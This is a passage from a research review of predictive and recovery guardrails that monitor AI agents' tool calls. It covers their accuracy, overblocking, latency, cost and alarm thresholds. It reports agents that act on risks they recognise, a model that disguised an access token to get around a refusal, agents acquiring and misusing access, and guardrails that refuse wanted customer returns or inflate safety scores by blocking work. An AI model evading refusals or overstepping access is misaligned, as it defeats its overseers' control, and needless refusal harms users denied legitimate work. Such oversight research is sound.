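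SafeMCP had an advantage in both of these benchmarks because Wang and colleagues built its training data with tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm. They designed a third test themselves, PowerSeeking Bench, which uses 112 prompts to check whether an agent acquires more access and then misuses it. SafeMCP's safety scores on this test ranged from 0.88 to 0.97. A test with unfamiliar tools from another research group would better show whether the model has learned to predict consequences or has mainly learned which tools are dangerous.

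### POLAR: looking for a way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, check whether an action can be undone instead of predicting whether it will cause harm. For each tool that changes something, a person called the curator records how its effects could be reversed. POLAR combines these records with the current contents of the database and searches for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed call. The records use five relations:

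| Relation | Example | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses the action | Unlocking an account after locking it | w |
| The same tool can reverse it while a condition holds | Changing the number of bags on a reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| A further action compensates at some cost | Changing a flight and paying the price difference | w × (1 − loss) |
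| The action uses up something irreplaceable | Using a single-use certificate | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | Emailing a certificate to a customer | 0 |

Here w is the curator's confidence in the record, from 0 to 1, and the loss is a number for whatever the compensation doesn't restore, such as a fee. The score of a whole sequence π is that of its weakest step u:

φ(π) = min φ(u)

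POLAR lets the call run if it finds a complete sequence with a score of at least 0.80. Otherwise, it replaces the agent's message with a fixed refusal.

Suppose an airline agent proposes to book a flight. Cancelling would compensate for the booking, but the customer would pay a fee. If the curator's confidence is 0.95 and the loss is 0.10, the score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855, and the booking goes ahead. Adding a bag with a score of 0.99 leaves the total at 0.855, because the total is the lowest score of any step. If the fee is higher and the curator sets the loss at 0.20, the score falls to 0.76 and POLAR refuses. If the agent also proposes to email the customer a certificate, the total is 0. The weights in this example are invented, but 0.855 is one of the four scores that approved calls received in Kang and colleagues' tests.

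Using the weakest step makes a refusal easy to explain, since POLAR can identify the step responsible. But POLAR can approve a series of calls that each carry a small fee, even if the total exceeds a single fee it would refuse. The search also doesn't simulate the state after the call or carry out the recovery, so an approved call may be harder to undo than it appears from the records.

### When refusal helps and when it hurts

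Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench's simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Six agents attempted 150 runs in each domain with each guardrail. The table gives the average task reward without a guardrail and with POLAR:

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
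| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 | 0.133 → 0.081 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

POLAR raised the reward in only 8 of the 18 combinations. It helped the four weakest airline agents and harmed the two strongest. Because some runs ended in technical errors, Kang and colleagues also ran a comparison limited to matching runs that finished both with and without POLAR. In that comparison, POLAR clearly raised the reward in four combinations and clearly lowered it in another four. In the other ten, the direction of the effect is uncertain.

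The losses in retail probably come from POLAR refusing what customers asked for. It most often blocked returns and exchanges there, because they have effects outside the shop's system. It blocked 150 attempts by gpt-oss-120B to return delivered items. A return may be hard to reverse, but a customer who asks for one usually wants it. POLAR's score doesn't take the customer's request into account, so it can't distinguish a wanted return from a mistaken one. Kang and colleagues also wrote a version that asks the customer to confirm, but their surviving records are too inconsistent to show how well it works.

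The gains for airline agents may have little to do with reversibility. The airline records contain no exact inverses, so a version of POLAR that accepts only exact inverses refuses nearly every change. For Qwen3-8B, this version raised the average reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of experiments. A weak agent makes many wrong changes, so it may score better by making fewer of them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown POLAR to be better than a simple blocker.

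They also compared POLAR with simplified versions of two other methods. One, based on InferAct, has GPT-4o-mini judge each change before it runs. The other, based on SagaLLM, uses a register of compensating actions. POLAR did better than the InferAct version for all six airline agents, but using no guardrail gave the highest reward in 8 of the 18 combinations overall. Because the two versions are simplified, the results don't show how the published systems would rank.

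Task reward also doesn't measure prevented harm. An agent can fail a task harmlessly by doing nothing, or complete it after making an unnecessary change and reversing it. Kang and colleagues recorded 1,745 blocked decisions but have no independent labels showing which were harmful, so POLAR's detection and false-alarm rates are unknown. A fair test of its main purpose would need such labels.

### ReGuard: can failure still be avoided?

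Refusing to act is sometimes dangerous. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that an agent steering a car towards an obstacle can cause a crash by doing nothing. Their guardrail, ReGuard, is based on control theory, the study of how to keep machines such as aircraft and robots within safe limits. It estimates whether failure would still be avoidable after the proposed action and, if not, substitutes its own action.

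The method requires a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far a state s is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. For a driver, the margin could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a situation z is the smallest margin that the agent will ever reach if it does everything possible to stay safe:

V(z) = max_π min_t ℓ(sₜ)

where π is a way of choosing actions and t is the time step. If V(z) is negative, no choice of actions can prevent failure. The value of a particular action a is

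Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(s′), E[V(z′)]}

where s′ is the next state, z′ is the agent's new situation, and E is the expected value. The agent's own action runs if Q is positive. Otherwise, ReGuard chooses the action with the highest Q.

Suppose a shopping cart contains items that cost $40, $30, $20 and $10, the budget is $45, and the agent can remove two items before checkout. Only the total at checkout counts. If the agent first removes the $20 item, it can still remove the $40 one and finish at $40, which is $5 under budget. The value is therefore $5, and ReGuard allows the action. Removing the $10 item first does no harm in itself, but the lowest total the agent can then reach is $50, which is $5 over budget. The value is −$5, so ReGuard removes the $40 item instead.

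POLAR therefore requires a way back to an earlier state, while ReGuard only requires a safe way to continue. A customer's return is hard to reverse but rarely leads to failure, so ReGuard's approach would usually allow it.

Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard from a one-billion-parameter language model in a simulator. Each action changes the simulated world, and the resulting margin to failure is the reward signal, so nobody has to label actions as safe or unsafe. The method needs a reliable simulator and a measurable form of failure. Failure is easy to measure for a budget, but it would be much harder to define a distance to failure for a leaked document or a deleted database.

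### ReGuard's three tests

In the main test, an agent steered a simulated car between obstacles using only text descriptions. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it chose every action, compared with 31.7% for GPT-4o and 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A version with exact knowledge of the simulated world reached 85.2%, so learning from text lowered the success rate by only 7.9 percentage points.

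ReGuard was less reliable as a monitor. It correctly approved 99% of the actions from which its own fallback could recover, but it recognised only 56% of those from which the fallback would fail. It therefore approved many actions by overestimating its ability to correct them later.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to supervise several Llama agents, letting it intervene only when it predicted failure. It raised each agent's success rate without retraining. A version of Llama Guard they had trained for driving produced the fewest crashes, but only because it stopped the simulation when it detected danger, which a real car can't do.

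They also combined Llama Guard's warnings with a separate recovery policy. That policy reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, but it barely helped as a fallback. Llama Guard had learned to recognise actions that would cause a crash immediately, so by the time it handed over control, the car often couldn't avoid crashing. ReGuard learned the warning and the recovery together, so it could intervene while its own fallback still had time to work. This result supports predicting consequences more clearly than SafePred's long-term tasks do, because even an accurate warning was of little use here unless it came early.

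In the shopping test, the agent could remove up to five items to bring the cart below $50. ReGuard and GPT-4o, which had no special training, each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the small model ReGuard was trained from succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to measure the difference accurately, but the result suggests that a capable general model may not need a trained guardrail for a problem this simple.

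In the last test, ReGuard gave written advice to a driver played by another language model. The driver reached the goal safely in 44.9% of runs with no guardrail and in 64.2% with ReGuard's advice, although ReGuard had to intervene in 62.1% of the steps. A second simulated driver followed advice only if it sounded urgent, and its success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering action in its prompt, so these gains measure how well it persuaded the simulated drivers to take that action.

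## Experiments that alter the prediction

A predictive guardrail may make an agent safer in a live test for reasons other than its forecasts. Suppose an agent is about to publish a report that contains customers' names, and a guardrail sends the draft back with a reminder of the privacy policy. The agent rereads the draft and removes the names. A guardrail that sent back a random third of drafts would sometimes have the same effect.

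A gate can reduce rule violations without predicting risk, because it gives the agent another attempt, repeats the rules just before the agent acts, and stops some work, which then can't break a rule. In *IS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated household tasks, reasoning about safety made agents safer but less successful at their tasks, so a gate that only prompts such reasoning could have the same effects. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, proposes judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing such actions when agents get the same number of attempts.

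Zhao and colleagues ran a more direct test in which they changed only the guardrail's forecast. They had already run two other experiments, one on how much forecasts control the agent and one on how accurate the forecasts are.

### Optional and enforced forecasts

The first experiment had three settings. With no prediction, the agent acted alone. With optional prediction, the agent could ask a world model about an action it was considering and could ignore the answer. With enforced prediction, the world model checked each eligible action before it ran. A blocked action went back to the agent with an explanation, as in SafePred, and the world model checked the revised action too.

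Zhao and colleagues tested four agents, each of which also used its language model as the world model. They mention seven policy models in the abstract, but they seem to mean the seven predictors in the second experiment.

The digital environment came from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*. It has 210 tasks in fields such as finance and healthcare. The user's requests are harmless, and the danger is that the agent opens the wrong record or discloses more than it should. Safety adherence is a score out of 100 that falls with each violation, so an agent that does nothing keeps a perfect score. Liu and colleagues therefore multiply it by a second score that consists mostly of task completion. Zhao and colleagues report the two separately:

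| Agent | Safety adherence: no prediction | Optional | Enforced | Task completion: no prediction | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 82.41 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 77.26 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.16 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 85.15 |

Enforced prediction raised safety adherence for all four agents, though GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less of their work. Optional prediction raised safety adherence for two agents and lowered it for the other two.

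Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. Zhao and colleagues repeated the Qwen test with two other world models and ran a new baseline without prediction each time. The three baselines should differ only by chance, and their safety adherence ranged from 76.81 to 78.79. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points under enforced prediction is only slightly larger than that range. The harm from optional prediction is better established for Qwen, because safety adherence also fell with the other two world models, by 5.9 and 4.8 points. Enforcing prediction helped with both, but by only 2.7 and 3.7 points, compared with 8.3 when Qwen made its own forecasts.

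Agents chose to consult the world model's optional forecasts in 25% to 47% of the digital runs, and their next proposal differed from the original about nine times in ten. But the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%, so most of the changes did not improve safety.

### Mixed results on household tasks

In the household environment, the main measure is the share of scored runs in which the agent completed the task and passed the safety checks. Enforcement lowered this share for GLM, from 28.29% to 21.15%. The share fell slightly for GPT-5.6-Terra, from 27.50% to 26.00%, and hardly changed for Qwen. With enforcement, the share of GPT-5.6-Terra's attempted actions that failed also rose, from 6.08% to 12.66%.

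When prediction was optional, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model in this environment, but its share of safe successes still fell by 5.5 points. Chance or the extra tool description in the prompt could have caused that drop, but forecasts could not. Since a similar drop occurred without forecasts, GLM's loss of 7.1 points is weak evidence that enforcement made it less safe.

Gemini shows the only clear improvement, with its rate of safe successes rising from 20.38% without prediction to 32.98% with enforced prediction. These percentages fit 32 safe successes in 157 scored runs and 31 in 94. If those are the true counts, the rate rose only because fewer runs were scored, and the improvement could disappear if the missing runs were mostly difficult tasks.

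### How accuracy hides missed risks

The second experiment tested the forecasts on recorded runs. A predictor received the history and a proposed action, then judged whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule. The later action could be up to five actions after the proposed one in the digital environment, and up to two in the household environment. The correct answer was what happened in the recorded run.

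Accuracy is a poor measure here because most actions are harmless. The table shows an invented predictor that judges 100 actions, 10 of which are risky:

| Action judged | Risky actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Accuracy | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | 8 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 93% | 80% |
| The fifth action after it | 2 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 91% | 20% |

The predictor now misses eight of the ten risky actions, but its accuracy falls by only two points. A predictor that never raised an alarm would still be 90% accurate.

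Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in several real predictors. Accuracy stayed fairly stable at longer horizons, but the detection rate dropped sharply after the proposed action. The predictors also became worse at identifying which rule an action would break. However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agent environments, kept a comparatively steady detection rate when it judged later actions directly, and some predictors recovered at later steps in the household tasks.

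Giving predictors the full safety rules could improve detection of risky actions without giving the highest accuracy. Predicting each intermediate step didn't reliably help either. With the full rules, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate at the longest digital horizon when it predicted each step than when it made a direct judgment, but it detected fewer of the risky actions.

The test is stricter than a guardrail needs. If a model predicts a leak at the fourth action and it happens at the fifth, the prediction earns no credit and counts as a false alarm, though a guardrail could still have used the warning. The model must also predict what the agent will choose to do, and a recorded run contains only one of the possible choices. The results show that these models can't reliably predict the particular later step at which a risk will occur. They may be better at recognising that a run is likely to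 become risky at some point.

Training can improve forecasts considerably. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict exactly what a text environment would return after each action. In a household game, the best model without special training, given three examples, was right 77% of the time, while a trained model with seven billion parameters was right 99.9% of the time. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 66% and 79%. In a benchmark of software tools, none of the untrained models matched a single response exactly, and the trained one matched 49%. A prediction there can fail because of one wrong word even if its meaning is right, but tool responses are still clearly harder to predict than responses in the household game.

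Errors also build up when a model continues from its own predictions. Li and colleagues let agents work in a simulated copy of WebShop, then replayed their actions in the real environment. With one trained world model, GPT-4o's replayed actions succeeded 56% as often as when it worked in the real environment. Starting the simulation from real search results raised this to nearly 100%. A guardrail that makes a new forecast from the latest real observation should therefore do better than one that predicts a long sequence in advance.

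### Empty, irrelevant and inverted forecasts

In the third experiment, Zhao and colleagues used the gate from the enforced setting and altered its feedback in the digital environment. They removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated sentences or filler, or damaged its key words. In these four conditions, the gate still used the world model's original judgment of whether the action was risky. Only the inverted condition reversed that judgment, and with it the gate's decision to allow or block the action.

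They also replaced the forecast with a real result. A sandbox ran the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the outcome against the available safety rules. Each pair in the table gives safety adherence and then task completion:

| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemini-3.7-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 / 83.6 | 69.5 / 88.1 | 64.4 / 85.7 |
| Original forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
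| Inverted forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 100.0 / 4.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 82.4 / 89.7 | 73.8 / 78.6 |

Every agent had its highest safety adherence in the table when the forecasts were inverted. This is probably because most proposed actions are harmless, so a gate that uses inverted forecasts blocks most of them, and an agent that can do very little breaks few rules. A high safety score therefore can't be treated as evidence of good forecasts.

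The experiment doesn't show whether the original forecasts were useful. Task completion could collapse even if they were useless, because inverting a gate that approved 90% of actions at random would leave it approving only 10%. A better control, which the experiment lacked, would shuffle the verdicts so that the gate blocked as many actions as before but chose them at random. If safety adherence stayed the same after shuffling, the gain would come from the amount of blocking. If it fell, the forecasts would have helped to choose the right actions to block.

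Replacing the explanation with irrelevant text is a narrower test, because the gate's judgment still comes from the real forecast. With irrelevant explanations, Qwen's safety adherence rose to 88.6 and its task completion fell to 71.9. Qwen therefore didn't need an informative explanation to follow the safety rules, but it seems to have needed one to find an acceptable way to finish the task. Multiplying the two averages roughly approximates the combined score that Liu and colleagues use. The product is 64 without prediction, 70 with the original forecast and 64 with irrelevant text, so replacing the explanation cancelled the gate's benefit on this measure.

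For GLM, empty, irrelevant and damaged explanations also raised safety adherence and lowered task completion. For Gemini, all three lowered both, so Gemini probably did use the content of the explanations.

The sandbox tests whether wrong forecasts were the main problem. They apparently weren't for Qwen and GLM, whose safety adherence barely changed when they were given a verified result. Gemini's adherence rose by 10 points with no loss of task completion, which suggests that better forecasts would make it considerably safer. All three agents still committed violations. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to later decisions that don't preserve what the sandbox established. The sandbox's safety checks may also have missed violations that the final audit counted.

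The experiment covered three agents in one environment, and no margins of error were published. It can show that a guardrail may raise safety scores without informative explanations, but not how common this is among predictive guardrails.

### When a correct forecast doesn't help

An agent can misuse even a correct forecast. In one case from Zhao and colleagues, an agent consulted the world model before filing a compliance report because it recognised filing was irreversible. The forecast gave a risk of zero, and the agent filed the report as planned. The audit recorded a breach of an access rule. In two similar cases, the agent also treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of a plan it had already made.

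Another failure is harder to blame on the agent, which had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised the agent to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model lowered its risk estimate to 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The gate let the action run, and the safety check failed.

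*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) gave agents forecasts that were always correct, which ruled out inaccurate predictions as an explanation for failure. The agents played grid games, moved through rooms and controlled a robot arm. Before acting, they could try an action in an exact copy of the environment. Average task success still fell for six of nine models, stayed the same for one and rose for two.

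Consulting the copy often didn't help. Llama 4 Maverick consulted it in 99.6% of runs, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 consulted it in 21% of runs and improved from 47% to 48%. When Qian and colleagues required every agent to simulate its actions first, average performance fell further on every task. Agents often kept planning after they had enough information, got stuck in loops or misread the results. They also tended to test one favoured action instead of comparing several.

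These experiments measured task success, not safety, and used models that are now well behind the best. They are most relevant when the agent can choose whether to consult the prediction. A gate that blocks an action doesn't depend on that choice, though the agent still has to find a better action.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple formula for when intervention is worthwhile. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without it, r the share of those that it rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

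p · r − (1 − p) · d

In a pilot test on household tasks, p was about 0.89, r about 0.12 and d about 0.56. At these values, intervention should raise the success rate by about 4.5 percentage points, because there were few successful runs to disrupt. If only half of the runs failed, intervention with the same r and d would lower the success rate by 22 points.

Vasudev and colleagues' predictor separated failing runs from successful ones with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a set of difficult questions, undoing an agent's last step when the predictor expected failure lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38% but left GLM-4.7's at 70.3%. The predictor was somewhat less accurate for MiniMax (0.90 against 0.97), but the researchers attribute most of the difference in outcomes to how well each agent recovers from an interruption. For a safety guardrail, missing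 a harmful action can be worse than interrupting a harmless one, so spoiling several ordinary tasks may be acceptable if it prevents the loss of a production database.

### Recognising a risk and acting on it

Even without a forecast, agents may also know about a danger and go ahead anyway. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built three tests from 328 risky runs in ToolEmu, the environment with simulated tools. In the first, they described the situation in general terms and asked the agent whether the action was risky. In the second, they asked the same question about the detailed record of the run. In the third, they put the agent in the same situation, just before the risky action, and let it choose what to do.

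GPT-4o recognised 99.7% of the risks in the general descriptions and 81.1% in the detailed records, but acted safely in only 9.1% of the cases. The other eight models also scored highest on the general descriptions and lowest on acting safely, which they did in at most 25.6% of cases. The gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it didn't shrink in more capable models, though all nine are old by current standards.

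The real gap is probably smaller than the measured one. Every case in the first two tests was risky, so a model that answered "yes" each time would get a perfect score. The cases also came from runs in which agents had already behaved dangerously, which makes low scores on the third test more likely.

Tang and colleagues then tried two remedies. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised GPT-4o's rate of safe behaviour from 9.1% to 53.6%. A system in which the same model also checked each proposed action, after summarising the situation in general terms, reached 72.3%. For GPT-4o-mini, the guidelines raised the rate from 8.5% to 26.8%, and the checking system reached 71.6%. A separate check can therefore improve safety much more than guidelines alone, even when it uses the same model as the agent. Neither remedy used a world model to simulate the next state, so a fair test of prediction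 should include both as baselines.

### The case for predictive guardrails

The best evidence against Zhao and colleagues' argument comes from their own digital tests. Enforced prediction raised safety adherence for all four agents, and for Qwen it did so with all three world models. The rough combined score also rose for every agent, from 64 to 70 for Qwen and by two or three points for the others. So the gains don't come only from the agents doing less work, as they do when the forecasts are inverted.

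The world models in those live tests were also general language models that Zhao and colleagues hadn't trained to predict risk, so their poor forecasts are weak evidence against models that have been. Guardrails such as DreamGuard and VANGUARD are trained to predict risk, and both did worse without prediction in their developers' own tests.

Neither point fully establishes whether prediction causes the improvement. The digital tests don't include a comparison with a reactive gate that uses the same model, rules and number of attempts but makes no forecast. Such a gate might do equally well, because an agent that opens the wrong customer's record breaks a rule immediately. Tasks in which the harm appears only several steps later would test prediction better.

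A forecast may be most useful just before a single irreversible action. In WebShop, checking out ends the task, so the agent can't correct a wrong purchase. Li and colleagues had agents simulate the checkout with a trained world model and continue only if the model predicted success. With up to four of these checks per task, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 33.9%, GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 65%. All seven agents did better with the checks.

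More checks didn't always help. With a limit of 50 checks, GPT-5 succeeded in 51.5% of tasks and Claude in 62%, so most of their gains disappeared. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's later behaviour and make the predictions less reliable. The experiment didn't include an agent that had to reconsider its purchase without a forecast, so some of the improvement may come from the extra chance to keep shopping.

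## Delay, cost and error rates: where to set the threshold

Nearly all of an agent's calls are harmless, but a guardrail still delays them and blocks some by mistake. Whether the delays and mistaken blocks are acceptable depends on how common harm is, how severe it is, and how much of it the operator could undo.

### Seconds per check

Lin and colleagues timed seven guardrails on four benchmarks, from the moment each received a proposed action until it returned a verdict. The last column shows how much the mean time would add to a run of 50 calls.

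| Guardrail | Seconds per check, fastest to slowest benchmark | Mean | Added over 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGuard | 0.016 to 0.034 | 0.025 | 1.25 seconds |
| TRACES | 0.066 to 0.106 | 0.08 | 4 seconds |
| PolicyGuard | 0.063 to 0.128 | 0.09 | 4 seconds |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.130 to 0.446 | 0.22 | 11 seconds |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 0.845 to 1.182 | 1.07 | 54 seconds |
| GuardAgent | 5.3 to 7.0 | 6.3 | 5 minutes |
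| SafePred | 7.3 to 19.4 | 10.6 | almost 9 minutes |

The guardrails that generate the most text are the slowest. GuardAgent generates code for its checks and SafePred generates written forecasts, while DreamGuard generates no text.

Lin and colleagues had an interest in the result because they built DreamGuard, the fastest system in the table, and they ran its competitors themselves. A setup that disadvantaged the competitors could explain DreamGuard's lead over TRACES, which few users would notice anyway, but it is unlikely to explain why DreamGuard was more than 400 times faster than SafePred. Lin and colleagues used a single NVIDIA H100, an expensive data-centre processor, and the checks would probably take longer on cheaper hardware.

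*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found a similar ranking by delay among guardrails for robots. A purely rule-based system added almost no time to a task, and guardrails that call one specially trained model added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. RoboSafe, which reasons about every small movement before the robot makes it, added 22.81 seconds.

A delay is more noticeable when the agent itself is fast. In *Safety Sentry* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5.5 took 3.75 seconds per step, and the guardrail added 1.57 seconds on an older NVIDIA A40. Llama Guard 3 needed only 0.15 seconds on the same processor, but it returned only "safe" or "unsafe", while Safety Sentry also gave a reason and, where necessary, a question for the user. With SafePred's average delay, each step of the GPT-5.5 agent would take almost four times as long. The delay was smaller in *StepGuard* (2026), where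 the guardrail took 0.6 seconds per check and accounted for about 7% of the total time on AgentDojo tasks.

The time per check doesn't include the replanning that follows a refusal. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) measured both for a guardrail called TRIAD. The average step grew from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds. The longest delays, up to 24.17 seconds, typically occurred when the history was long and the agent used all its attempts. The extra time may be worthwhile, since sending calls back for revision saved many tasks in the live tests of TS-Guard.

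Developers can also make guardrails faster by having them check less. *AgentDoG 1.5* gives speed as a reason for auditing each run only once, just before the final reply. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guardrail for a commercial service that must answer 90% of requests within 0.1 seconds. Its median response time was 0.019 to 0.025 seconds, excluding network time. But it rejects any input longer than 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) without reading it, which affected 2.1% of real traffic. The history of a long agent run could easily exceed that limit.

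### Tokens

Model providers charge by the token, so the number of tokens is a rough guide to cost. Zhao and colleagues counted them in their comparison of optional and enforced prediction:

| Setting | Tokens per digital task | Tokens per household task |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 134,711 | 44,681 |
| Optional prediction | 288,096 | 45,675 |
| Enforced prediction | 850,448 | 140,806 |

Enforced prediction used 6.31 times as many tokens as no prediction in the digital tasks and 3.15 times as many in the household tasks. These counts include the requests to the world model, the history and safety rules repeated in each request, and the agent's replanning after a block. Optional prediction added almost no tokens in the household tasks because the agents seldom asked for a forecast.

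The bill won't necessarily rise by the same factor. Much of the increase is repeated input, which providers usually price below newly written text. An operator could also use a cheaper model for the forecasts than for the agent. DreamGuard avoids most of this cost because it doesn't reread the history.

### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose that 1 call in 1,000 is harmful, and that a guardrail detects 90% of the harmful calls and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 calls, the results would be:

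| Verdict | Harmful calls | Harmless calls |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 90 | 999 |
| Allowed | 10 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are correct, or about 8%. In general, if π is the share of calls that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

P(harmful | alarm) = d·π / (d·π + f·(1 − π))

In a benchmark where half of the calls are harmful, 99% of the same guardrail's alarms would be correct. Scores such as F1 depend on the share of harmful calls, so they don't carry over from a benchmark to ordinary use. DreamGuard had an F1 of 96.4 on SafetyDrift, counted by run. If only 1 run in 100 were unsafe, about 21% of its alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

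Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct alarms much more here than detecting the last few harmful calls. With perfect detection and the same false-alarm rate, 9% of alarms would be correct, compared with 47% with 90% detection and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

If a person spends a minute on each alarm, reviewing all 1,089 takes 18 hours, more than 16 of them on harmless calls. The reviewer may also approve harmful calls. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate a reviewer would stop about 12 of the 90 harmful calls the guardrail flagged. A reviewer who receives a specific warning might do better than testers who saw an ordinary prompt, but receiving mostly false warnings would reduce any improvement.

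False alarms also add up within a run. If errors are independent and the false-alarm rate is 1% per call, a harmless run of 50 calls has a 39% chance of at least one alarm (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). To keep that chance below 5%, the rate per call would have to be about 0.1%. Real errors probably cluster, because a guardrail that wrongly flags a company's deployment script once will tend to flag it every time. Fewer runs would then have an alarm, but those runs would have several.

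### Deriving a threshold

A guardrail that estimates the probability of harm still needs a rule for when to stop a call. None of the guardrail studies derives its threshold from the costs of stopping a safe call and allowing a harmful one. The derivation below is original, but it uses only textbook decision theory and invented costs.

Let p be the probability that a call is harmful, given everything the guardrail knows. Let c be the cost of a needless stop, including the delay and any lost work, and let L be the loss that a correct stop avoids. Stopping the call has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c, and running it has an expected cost of p·L. Stopping is cheaper when p·L > (1 − p)·c, which rearranges to

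p > c / (c + L)

If a needless stop costs $2 and the harm would cost $100,000, the threshold is 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.

Now suppose the operator can try to undo the harm, at a cost of R, and succeeds with probability u. The expected loss from a harmful call is then no longer L but

(1 − u)·L + u·R

With u = 0.99 and R = $50, this comes to $1,000 + $49.50 = $1,049.50. The threshold rises to about 0.0019, or 1 in 526, so a call must be almost 100 times as likely to be harmful before it is worth stopping.

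This difference can decide whether a guardrail is useful at all. Take the guardrail from the earlier example, and assume that every harmful call would cost $100,000:

| Evidence | Probability of harm | Without undo (threshold 0.00002) | With undo (threshold 0.0019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.001 | Stop | Run |
| Check raises an alarm | 0.083 | Stop | Stop |
| Check raises no alarm | 0.0001 | Stop | Run |

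When a call can't be undone, the rule stops it even if it passes the guardrail's check, because it is still five times as likely to be harmful as the threshold allows. An operator should either prevent the agent from making such calls or find a much better check. If undo is available, the rule stops only the calls the guardrail flags, and most calls run.

Most agents also make calls that could not cost $100,000, so a single threshold for all calls makes little sense. L could be close to zero for reading a file in the project folder and enormous for deleting a production volume. The threshold should depend on what the call can affect, and the request at PocketOS did not include that information.

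The result is also sensitive to u, which is zero for a disclosure because it cannot be undone. If undo succeeds 90% of the time instead of 99%, the expected loss is $10,045 and the threshold falls to about 0.0002. Even at 99%, nearly all of the loss comes from cases in which recovery fails. Operators would need about 300 consecutive successful recoveries to be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Waghmare and Sufi's tests on files, Git and SQLite had only two to four cases for each condition.

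The formula assumes that a stop prevents the harm. OpenAI's model worked around a refusal by disguising an access token, and if agents did this half the time, a stop would avoid only half the loss and the threshold would roughly double. Asking a person changes the calculation too. If a question costs h whether or not the call is harmful, and the reviewer catches a share q of the harmful calls, asking is better than running the call when

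p > h / (q·L)

With h = $2 and L = $100,000, the threshold is 0.00002 for a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful calls and 0.00015 for one who catches 13.6%. It wouldn't be worth asking the less attentive reviewer about a call that had already passed the check in the table, because asking would prevent so little harm, not because the call is safe enough.

### Scores that are not probabilities

These thresholds only work with calibrated probabilities. If a guardrail is calibrated, 2 in every 1,000 calls that it gives a 0.002 probability of harm will be harmful. No study cited here demonstrates calibration at such low values.

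Showing that a guardrail predicts very small probabilities of harm accurately would take a lot of data. A researcher would have to label 500,000 calls with a true probability of harm of 0.00002 to find about ten harmful ones. Small tests give imprecise estimates even of false alarm rates. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), a guardrail that scans what tools return raised no false alarms on 110 harmless responses, but the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate still extended to 2.7%. At a rate of 2.7%, an agent that reads 50 harmless responses would have about a 75% chance of at least one false alarm.

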